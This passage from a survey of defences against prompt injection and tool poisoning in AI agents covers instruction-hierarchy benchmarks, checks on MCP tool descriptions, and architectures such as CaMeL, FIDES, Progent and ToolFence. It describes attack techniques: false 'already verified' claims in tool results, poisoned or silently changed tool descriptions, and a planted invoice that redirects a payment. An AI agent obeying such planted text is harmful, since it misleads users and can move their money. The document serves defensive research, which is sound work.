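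| Model | In the user's message | In a mock tool result | In the user's message, with warning | In a mock tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

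The hierarchy appears to have inverted, with text at the lowest level gaining influence. In the most striking case, GPT-5.4, a simple warning almost eliminated successful attacks when the submission was in the user's message. The warning did nothing for the wrapped version, even though it appeared in both the system prompt and the mock tool's description. Gemma did better with wrapping once it had the warning, the one clear improvement in the study.

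On both of the other tasks, wrapping made Qwen3-8B much easier to manipulate but had little clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some searches found a very successful attack and others found almost nothing, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their exact size.

Gros and Gleave speculate that models learn in training to treat tool results as a source of truth. Many of the successful attacks falsely claimed that the answer had already passed a check, and such a claim may be more believable in a tool result. This suggests that a model can accept a tool output's factual claims while giving little weight to its instructions. A judge that accepts a false fact has not necessarily disobeyed its hierarchy, because tool outputs are supposed to provide facts. This distinction might help explain why GPT-5.4 never followed the instructions planted in tool outputs in Sakib and colleagues'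 experiment. Another possible reason is that their experiment used a single template, whereas Gros and Gleave searched for the best attack.

The study used judges with no real tools, so its rates do not carry over to agents that send emails or make payments. But it is evidence against the common argument that text must be safe in a tool result because the developer's rules give tool results no authority.

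### What IH-Benchmark measures

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) examines more directly whether models use supplied content without treating it as having authority to give instructions. In its tests, a tool output can supply information for the user's task but has no authority to add requirements. A model therefore fails if it summarises an email correctly but switches to another language because of an instruction in the email.

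The benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one. In some of the conflicts, the user challenges a rule in the system message, and in the others, content returned by a tool conflicts with what the user wants. The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each. On average, models complied with the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6% of conflicts between system and user, but in only 69.6% of conflicts between user and tool. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and models that did well on system-user conflicts did not always do well on user-tool conflicts.

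The two groups test partly different requirements, so the gap between 84.6% and 69.6% is not due to source alone. Some of the failures for tool outputs concern the language or format of the answer, so a failure rate of about 30% does not mean that attackers could take over the agent 30% of the time. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised tool actions than at ignoring instructions that changed the language or facts of their answer. The invoice agent could therefore refuse to make a second payment but still give the user a false account of the first.

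McCauley and colleagues also varied how strongly the system message warned the model about tool outputs, from no warning to a detailed explanation of prompt injection. Stronger warnings helped some models, but the benefit also depended on how the tool output delivered the instruction. The conflicts all come from user messages or tool outputs, so a high score doesn't show how a model would handle a poisoned tool description.

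### Does training still help against adaptive attackers?

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the published defences they tried. Supporters of training reply that it still lowers the share of ordinary attacks that succeed, and that this is worth having even without a guarantee.

The failure rates from *IH-Challenge* can illustrate both positions if we treat them as the chance that a single attack succeeds. An attacker who sent one planted invoice to each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 159 before the training and 59 after it. That is a substantial reduction, and the companies need no extra software and lose very little of the model's capability. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts against one company would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once before the training and a 70% chance after it. That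 company is safer after the training but still not secure.

Real attempts are not independent, and the benchmarks do not measure the chance of a successful fraud. An attacker can also practise on a public model first, so even a single invoice may contain the attack that worked best in many trials. Training therefore helps less against attackers who prepare for a particular model than against those who copy known attacks.

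The reply has less support for poisoned descriptions. The gains in *IH-Challenge* come from a hierarchy of system, developer, user and tool instructions, which has no separate level for a supplier's description. The base rate for tool outputs could keep falling while the rate for descriptions stayed the same. Developers would have to train on poisoned descriptions and report those results separately to show that the training helps with both.

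## Checking or rewriting descriptions before the model reads them

Unlike most tool outputs, a tool description exists before the user's task begins. A client or security team can therefore examine it in advance and compare it with, for example, the version the user approved or the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. Since training may leave models willing to follow text in descriptions, there is a good case for keeping poisoned descriptions away from the model.

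The check has to use the description the server sends, which public registries do not hold. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. A client therefore has to fetch the definitions from each server and check them itself, or rely on someone who has.

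Researchers and security companies have developed four main methods. A defender can scan a tool's description for suspicious instructions, save an approved version and watch for changes, compare the description with the tool's code, or replace it with one written from the code.

### Scanning the text

The simplest scanners search descriptions for patterns typical of known attacks, such as an instruction to hide an action from the user. They are fast and use little computing power, and they can check tools on remote servers because they do not need the server's code.

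Description scanners can be close to useless. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's mcp-scanner, run with ten sets of patterns and no language model, on 1,907 agent sessions that used MCP servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings were almost no help in telling them apart. It missed planted instructions that an attacker had paraphrased. The test was somewhat harsh, because some of the tampering changed only a server's code, which no text scanner could detect. The comparison group also included sessions labelled "dormant", so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

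A scan that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for four patterns of tool poisoning and found no cases. Statistically, this puts the rate below 0.03%, but only for poisoning that the patterns would match. Kraishan checked findings by hand to measure the scanner's accuracy on the other seven types of weakness, but could not do this for poisoning because there were no findings. The study that Huang and colleagues cite put the rate at 5.5%. The rates probably differ more because the detectors count different things as poisoning than because the servers changed.

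A language model can recognise a paraphrased instruction, but it often cannot tell from the text alone whether the instruction is legitimate. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that a Cisco scanner with a language model as judge labelled some benign tools unsafe because they were powerful. Benign descriptions also contain many of the phrases that a cautious judge would look for. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) found risky cues, such as references to sensitive data or vague promises of better results, in 24.5% of 420 descriptions collected from public examples and documentation.

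Scanners also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (2026) compared three of them on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install for an agent. Of the 61,990 listings that all three scanners covered, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Some disagreement was inevitable because the scanners examined different features, but a user relying on a single scanner would get very different results depending on which one they chose.

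### Pinning and signing an approved version

Pinning means checking each tool definition against a hash of the approved version. Invariant Labs recommended it as a defense against rug pulls. Signing adds evidence of who wrote the definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that combines pinning and signing.

1. The supplier writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, parameters, version number and required permissions, and signs it with a private key.
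2. The client checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If the check fails, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block it.
3. If the tool is new, the client asks the user to approve it and then stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. Each time the client receives the definition again, it compares it with the stored record. It asks for approval again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number.

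The signature stops an outsider from publishing a tool under a trusted supplier's name, but it does not show that the description is true or harmless. Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, but they use that term for a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. A malicious supplier can sign a poisoned description with its own key. If the client accepts that key and the user approves the tool, ETDI will preserve the poisoned text.

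A server can also change what a tool does without changing its definition. In Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number, but its server starts uploading the user's financial documents. ETDI lets a definition include a hash of the tool's API contract (the formal specification of its inputs and outputs), but a server can change its behavior without changing the contract.

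*ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same test calls to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools began returning different results, although no server's reported version changed. At least one of these changes was benign, because the tool reports current conditions.

Whether users read the alerts will depend partly on how many they receive. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of server descriptions changed within 30 days. At that rate, a user with ten servers would see an alert about once every three months. Alerts would probably be more frequent in practice, because the registry holds only a summary of up to 100 characters for each server, while a server can have many tools with much longer descriptions.

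A changed hash is also a good reason to rerun the other checks. An alternative is to recheck the servers that have changed most often, but Bharti found that rechecking the 5% that had changed most often would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already in the registry, because most of the servers that changed had never changed before.

ETDI is a design with demonstration code, and Bhatt and colleagues report no attack tests. Jamshidi and colleagues tested signed descriptions, along with a rule-based filter and a language model that vetted descriptions before the main model read them. They built an artificial office assistant with tools for email, documents and calendars, and slightly altered some descriptions to encourage unnecessary access to sensitive information. The table gives their results as percentages.

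| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41.2 | 93.5 |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0 | 91.8 |
| Rule-based filter | 51.5 | 87.1 |
| Vetting by a language model | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| All three | 72.2 | 78.4 |

Signing made little difference, as expected for descriptions that were malicious from the start. Vetting helped most but substantially reduced utility. Even with all three defences, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded, and the assistant failed more than a fifth of its legitimate tasks. The exact loss of utility is uncertain, because these results imply a false-alarm rate of 18.8% for vetting, while another comparison in the same paper reports 28.2%.

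### Comparing the description with the code

A text scanner has to judge whether an instruction looks suspicious. This is easier if the defender also has the tool's code and can compare the description with it. For example, a weather tool's description might mention payments when nothing in its code involves them.

Song and colleagues built a detector on this idea in November 2026. A language model reads the tool's code, including any helper functions, and summarises what the tool does. It then compares the summary with the supplier's description. If the description contains an action or requirement that the summary does not support, the detector labels the tool as poisoned. The detector checks the tool before the agent uses it, without running it.

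They tested the detector on 503 cases, 377 poisoned and 126 benign. To make the poisoned cases, they inserted attack text from existing benchmarks into honest descriptions and left the code unchanged. The baselines were earlier detectors that read only the description. PromptArmor prompts a language model to find injected instructions, DataSentinel is a model fine-tuned to detect them, and a perplexity filter flags statistically unusual text. The table gives the results in per cent.

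| Detector | Accuracy | Poisoned tools missed | Benign tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and code, Qwen3-14B | 93.8 | 3.5 | 12.7 |
| Description and code, Qwen3-8B | 92.1 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Description only, Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| PromptArmor | 54.1 | 60.7 | 1.6 |
| DataSentinel, small | 47.5 | 65.3 | 14.3 |
| DataSentinel, large | 43.5 | 75.1 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 14.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

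The accuracy figures favor detectors that raise many alarms, since one that called every tool poisoned would score 75%. The two rows for Qwen3-8B are more informative. The model flagged nearly every tool when it saw only the description, but when it also saw the code, it flagged about a tenth of the benign tools and still caught most of the poisoned ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the code helps, although the prompts also differed. The method also needs a capable model, since its accuracy fell to 23.1% with Vicuna-7B, which is old and weak.

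False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tools are poisoned. At the rates for Qwen3-14B, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 126 unpoisoned tools, so only about one alarm in 14 would be real.

Many of those alarms would still point to a real fault. In 14 of the 15 false alarms that Song and colleagues examined, the detector had correctly found a mismatch, because the benign description covered more functionality than the benchmark's simplified code provided.

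Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% had a description that did not match the code. The most common fault was claiming functions that the code lacked. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Most of these mismatches could easily result from carelessness or later changes to the code, but they can mislead an agent as badly as deliberate lies.

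DCIChecker detects mismatches between a tool's description and its code. It sends a model one prompt asking whether the two are consistent, another asking whether they are inconsistent, and a third to settle any disagreement. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found 47.2% of the mismatches. The second found all of them but raised many more false alarms, and the full procedure found 97.5% with few false alarms.

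That last figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because half of the 400 tools came from the small group that DCIChecker had already flagged. If the same error rates hold for all the tools it checked, it finds about 83% of the mismatches. It still outperformed the security scanners in the comparison, catching 192 of the 197 mismatched tools, while Agent Scan caught 50 and MCP-Shield caught 21.

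*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports a weaker result for mcp-scanner, whose check of descriptions against code flagged only two mismatches in a sample of 100 servers, both false positives. Results evidently depend heavily on how a detector extracts the code and what it counts as a mismatch.

Song and colleagues also assume that the tool's code is benign. This is a strong assumption, since a supplier who writes a malicious description usually writes the code too. If the code steals data and the description openly mentions the data it collects, the two match and the tool passes the check. *MalTool* (2026) found that existing malware scanners, the usual answer to harmful code, missed much of the malicious tool code in its tests. Even a combination of scanners struggled with several types of harmful behaviour and flagged many benign tools.

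The checking model can also be vulnerable to the attacks it checks for. In two of the 503 cases, the planted text kept the model from returning a usable verdict. A client can treat a missing verdict as a failed check, but it would not detect an attack that made the model return a normal-looking approval.

### Writing a new description from the code

Someone must still decide what to do with a tool when a mismatch is found. TRUSTDESC, which Ye and colleagues presented in April 2026, avoids this decision by replacing the supplier's description with a newly generated one. It has three stages.

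The first stage, SliceMin, finds the code that belongs to the tool. It starts from the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows every function call from there. A language model then removes code that the tool can never reach. In one server, for example, a shared search function can filter papers by year, but the arXiv search tool never passes it a year. Without this step, a model might write that the tool supports filtering by year.

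The second stage, DescGen, writes a summary, a list of functions and a definition of the parameters. An attacker could try to influence this stage through text in the code, so DescGen first deletes all comments and documentation strings. It also cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters and uses a language model to remove promotional words from them.

The third stage, DynVer, tests the new description by running the tool. It turns each testable statement into a small task, has an agent carry it out, and removes or corrects any statement that proves false. According to one draft, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so DynVer changed the description to require the sign.

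Ye and colleagues evaluated TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones. This small gain shows that discarding the suppliers' descriptions did not make these tools harder to use. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds to generate. The most expensive model cost $0.106 per description and the slowest took 97.3 seconds, which is modest for a step the client performs once for each version of a tool.

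The security tests were more limited, covering only seven published examples of tool poisoning. The researchers checked the new descriptions by hand and found none of the planted instructions or biased terms. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since TRUSTDESC deletes the documentation strings where Python tools often keep their descriptions.

They also ran an adaptive test, in which a language model repeatedly renamed a tool's functions and variables to make it sound better. The agent then chose between the original tool and the renamed copy, which worked identically. The attack success rate was how often the agent chose the renamed copy, so an attack with no effect would score about 50%. The rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4% over 15 rounds, with no upward trend.

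These figures therefore do not mean that up to two thirds of attacks took control of the agent. Each round seems to have involved fewer than 50 choices, so chance could explain much of the variation. Renaming may still have given the attacker a slight advantage. The test did not cover attempts to get a harmful instruction into the generated description.

The generated descriptions also helped the agent avoid inferior tools, but they worked better for some faults than for others. The agent chose a copy with one disabled feature 18.8% of the time and a copy without its security checks 41.6% of the time, so an accurate description is only a weak guide to whether a tool is safe.

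Rewriting may also remove useful guidance that appears only in the original description. In the earlier example, the identity-check service's description includes an instruction to verify the user before any bank transfer. If nothing in the service's code enforces that order, a description based on the code would probably omit the instruction. Losing such guidance seldom mattered in the tests, where no more than two of the 208 tasks succeeded only with the original descriptions. But every task centred on one target tool, so the tests were not a good test of guidance about how tools should work together.

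### Four versions of the weather tool

The methods miss different problems, as four versions of the weather tool from the invoice example show. In the first, the tool's description contains an instruction to make an extra payment. In the second, the description contains a false claim that the tool is the best source of forecasts. In the third, the supplier replaces an honest description with a poisoned one after the user has approved the tool. In the fourth, the tool runs on a remote server and outsiders cannot see its code.

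| Method | Explicit command | False claim of quality | Change after approval | Hidden remote code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Catches familiar wording, often misses paraphrases | Usually misses it | Helps only if it runs again | Can check the text, with the same weaknesses |
| Pinning or signing | Misses it if the user approves the first version | Misses it | Catches any change to the definition | Catches changes to the definition but not to behaviour |
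| Comparison with code | Usually catches it | Catches false claims about functions, but not vague praise | Catches it if it runs again | Cannot run |
| Rewriting from code | Removes it | Usually removes it | Keeps the new text from the model | Cannot run |

The explicit command is the easiest case for the methods that use the tool's code, because a weather tool has no code that makes payments. Pinning does not help here because it only preserves the description the user approved.

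Comparing a tool's description with its code can expose some false claims, such as an offer of hourly forecasts when the code can only fetch daily ones. Code analysis could in principle also expose a false read-only label, because the code shows whether a tool changes anything. But the code does not show whose forecasts are most accurate, so a comparison gives no good basis for rejecting a tool's claim to be the most accurate. Rewriting handles that claim better, because nothing in the code would lead the generated description to repeat it.

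Pinning is the best defence against the third version, since the client detects the change without needing to determine whether the new text is malicious. It would also have caught the change in Microsoft's example of the tool that checks suppliers' bank details. With rewriting, the tool supplier's new text never reaches the model, but the client has to generate a new description if the code has changed. Pinning is of little use the first time an agent visits a WebMCP site, because there is no approved version to compare with.

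The fourth version is the hardest, and it is not rare. Kraishan could obtain code for only 66.3% of the servers in the registry. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random for their evaluation and had to drop eight that were remote or required paid accounts. Even if a remote supplier publishes its code, the client usually cannot confirm that the server runs that code. Scanning and pinning still work on the text the server sends, and repeated test calls like those in *ProbeID* can reveal some changes in behaviour. None of these methods shows what the server does with the data it receives.

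A client could sensibly combine the methods by generating or checking a description when the user installs a tool, pinning the result, and repeating the check when the hash changes. For remote tools, it would have to rely more on choosing trustworthy suppliers and limiting what the agent can do.

### Honest tools that return hostile text

Even a perfect check of every description would not stop an instruction planted in the invoice. The file-reading tool's description says that the tool returns the contents of a file. The supplier has signed the description, nobody has changed it, and it matches the code exactly. If the invoice contains a planted instruction, the tool will still return that instruction to the model with the rest of the file.

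All four methods examine the tool, but in this attack the hostile text comes from the sender of the invoice. The client has no approved version of a new invoice to compare it with, and the tool's code does not determine what the sender writes. A defender could scan the invoice when it arrives, but that would mean checking outputs during the task, when it is hard to tell a real request from a planted one.

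*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* had to leave 2,068 sessions out of its test of the scanner, which could check 1,907 others. In the excluded sessions, the agent used only built-in tools, so there was no MCP server for the scanner to inspect. Attack text could still reach the agent through files, web pages, retrieved documents, the agent's memory or the user's own messages.

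## Limiting what tool outputs can make an agent do

Neither training nor advance checks on tools can guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction, planted in an invoice, to make an extra payment. A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow such an instruction, and try to block the payment. To do this, the developer places ordinary software between the model and its tools to check each proposed call and refuse any that the user's task does not justify.

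### Checking each call outside the model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) bases this approach on complete mediation, an old security principle that requires the system to check every attempted access when it happens rather than rely on a broad permission granted at the start. An agent's valid login for the user's bank doesn't establish that the user wants a particular payment. Tool calls are a convenient place for the check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them, and that each call consists of a tool name and arguments that ordinary code can examine.

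In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that developers can make the models themselves secure. They note that a comparable weakness in image classifiers has not been fully solved after more than a decade. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle, each of which makes the agent less able to handle arbitrary tasks.

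In one of the strictest designs, the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. A looser design, plan-then-execute, has the model list its tool calls before it reads any outputs, and the software then runs only those calls. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, text planted in a calendar entry can change the email's contents, but it cannot change the recipient or add a second email.

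Another design suits an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still write a malicious file that the model wrongly counts as an invoice, but they could have done the same with a fake invoice.

### Two models, only one of them with tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the privileged model only their names.

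1. The privileged model asks for the invoice. The controller fetches it and stores the text as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for the account number and the amount in $VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores its answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
3. The privileged model calls the payment tool with $VAR2 and $VAR3, and the controller fills in the real values.

With this separation, a planted request for a second payment reaches only a model that cannot make payments. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that its output is one of those categories and pass it on, because a category name cannot contain an instruction.

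Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. Asking the user to approve every action seemed worse, because users would soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

The pattern also has a flaw that Willison did not notice at the time: the quarantined model supplies the values. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of agent defences, describes how an attacker can still exploit a fixed plan. An injection cannot add a call, but it can make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, which the plan then uses. In the invoice task, the attacker's account number could end up in $VAR2.

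### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to fix this flaw. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces the system, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how it works.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but no tool outputs. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
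2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program step by step and calls the tools it names.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and returns it in a required format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from an untrusted email counts as untrusted too.
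5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a security policy. A policy might let the agent read any email but send one only to a trusted address, and ask the user about any other address.

For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
account = ask_quarantined("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined("Find the amount due", invoice)
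pay(account, amount)
```

Nothing in the invoice can add a fifth line. The attacker can still influence the value of "account", but the interpreter records that the value came from the invoice and can apply a stricter rule to the payment.

Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defence that did not simply add more AI. Its developers reported that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo but did not consider prompt injection solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies.

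Two later papers from other teams, *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) and *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, where the team measured it, the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Team | Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL |
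|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Cao and Xiao | Qwen3-max | 66.3 | 43.1 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Li, Cao and Xiao | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 37.1 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3 | 73.2 | – | – |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests. In three of the four comparisons, it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by more than 20 percentage points, a far smaller drop than in Amazon's benchmark. The much smaller drop for Haiku 4.5 may be partly due to chance, since it comes from one run of 97 tasks with CaMeL and one without. CaMeL was also slower, taking 81.7 seconds on average in a sample of 200 cases with Qwen3-max, compared with 6.3 seconds for the unprotected agent, because it calls the models repeatedly to write and run its programs.

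Tracking values also misses information that leaks through a program's choice of path. A program can take one of two paths depending on an answer from the quarantined model. If an attacker can make that answer depend on a private fact, anyone who sees which path the program took learns the fact, even though no tagged value has left the system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore finds that, for some plans, it is not enough for tags to follow data but not the program's branches.

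### Labels on everything the agent reads

CaMeL uses a form of information-flow control, a security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, researchers at Microsoft apply the technique to an agent called FIDES, which can still change its plan as it works. Each piece of data gets a label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels:

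trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The first line means that anything partly based on untrusted text is untrusted. The second means that if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The software checks these labels before each tool call. Under the strictest rules, it allows a consequential action only if everything the action is based on is trusted, and allows an email to be sent only if every recipient may read its contents. The software treats the user's messages, the system message and the tool descriptions as trusted.

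An ordinary agent under these rules soon gets stuck, because one untrusted file in its context makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted outputs in variables while leaving trusted ones visible. If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on it.

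Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, in per cent.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |

With the rules in force, no attack succeeded, compared with 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent. This result is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real developer would have to label fields without knowing where attacks will appear.

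FIDES recovered some of the utility lost to the rules, except in the travel suite, where the rules seldom blocked anything and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. Better models can reduce such mistakes but cannot complete a task that the rules forbid.

### Rules about tools and arguments

Progent compares each tool call with a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't track where values came from. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's latest email. At first, the agent can only search for that email. When the agent finds that the list includes posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules that let the agent read more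 emails and post the summary.

Planted text could lead the model to propose a harmful rule in the same way. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the software accepts the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs approval only if it would allow something the old rules did not. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

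With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without a noticeable loss of utility. But in this test, the software approved every expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check provided no protection. The result mainly shows that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write. It also warns that planted text could loosen the rules during an update. Progent's solver now detects any such loosening, but someone still has to reject the change.

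*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the decision to models. Before the agent reads any tool outputs, a planner lists the tools the agent should need, in order, with a checklist for their arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out using the same tool to book one from London to New York. When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT allows the call if it only reads data. If the call would change something or contact a third party, a model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user. Another model removes instructions that conflict with the user's request from tool outputs. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 1.4%.

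The systems differ mainly in what they consult before a call.

| System | What it consults | What happens if the call fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The list of calls made before reading any output | The call does not run |
| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each argument | It blocks the call or asks the user |
| FIDES | Labels on the arguments and on the context behind the decision | It blocks the call and tells the agent |
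| Progent | Rules about tool names and argument values | It normally blocks the call and tells the agent why |
| DRIFT | The planned order and checklist, then a model's view of the user's intent | It asks the user |

### When the account number must come from the invoice

If an agent fixes its plan before reading an invoice, instructions in the invoice can't add a second payment. The intended payment is harder to protect because its account number has to come from the invoice, which the attacker may have written.

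If the policy accepts account numbers from untrusted files, the agent will pay forged invoices, but if it rejects them all, the agent can't pay any invoice without asking the user. This problem partly explains the low banking scores for FIDES. Costa and colleagues found that many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and that reading the file blocks most of the actions the agent then needs.

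A better policy would compare the account number with supplier records that outsiders cannot edit. The agent would pay known accounts automatically and ask the user about new or changed ones. This ordinary accounting control also protects human clerks, and CaMeL's policies can express it. The company has to keep the records up to date, and the user has to answer a question about each new supplier.

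### Attacks inside the expected tool

An attacker can redirect a payment without writing the invoice. Suppose an agent reads a genuine invoice and a stranger's email that gives a different account. If the agent uses that account, it calls the right tool with the right amount but the wrong recipient. Li, Cao and Xiao call this within-tool hijacking, and a check on tool names alone cannot catch it.

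Their system, ToolFence, starts with a model that reads only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. This model writes a set of permissions, each of which states where the sensitive arguments must come from. An argument may have to match a value in the user's request, or it may have to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. Each permission also applies to one stage of the task and has a limited number of uses. Ordinary software then allows a call c under a permission γ only if

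stage(c, γ) ∧ tool(c, γ) ∧ arguments(c, γ) ∧ uses(γ) > 0

All four conditions have to hold. In the invoice task, the permission would cover one payment to the account in the invoice file. A payment to the account number from the stranger's email would fail the argument check, and a second payment would fail the check on remaining uses. If the agent needs a legitimate step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews it and can add a permission.

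The check verifies where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. If an attacker forges the invoice, their account number comes from the right file and the payment goes through.

The table shows attack success rates with Qwen3-max, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Where the attack appears | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool outputs | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ASB | Tool outputs and the agent's stored memory | 40.2 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
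| AgentLAB | Several records, over a long task | 76.3 | 35.2 | 29.4 |

Without an attack, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it, and ToolFence made it take 1.63 times as long. ToolFence achieves much of CaMeL's protection with far less overhead. But the AgentDojo attacks used six standard templates, so the zero attack success rate is weak evidence that ToolFence would stop an attacker who knows how it works. The argument check doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, but the reviewing model can be misled. In AgentLAB, attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

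Li, Cao and Xiao also tested ToolFence with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the argument checks, which apply strict rules, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewer, which relies on a model's judgement, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence.

In a further test on two benchmarks, ToolFence accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five were in one task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. No check of the number's origin could have caught this, because it came from a trusted source.

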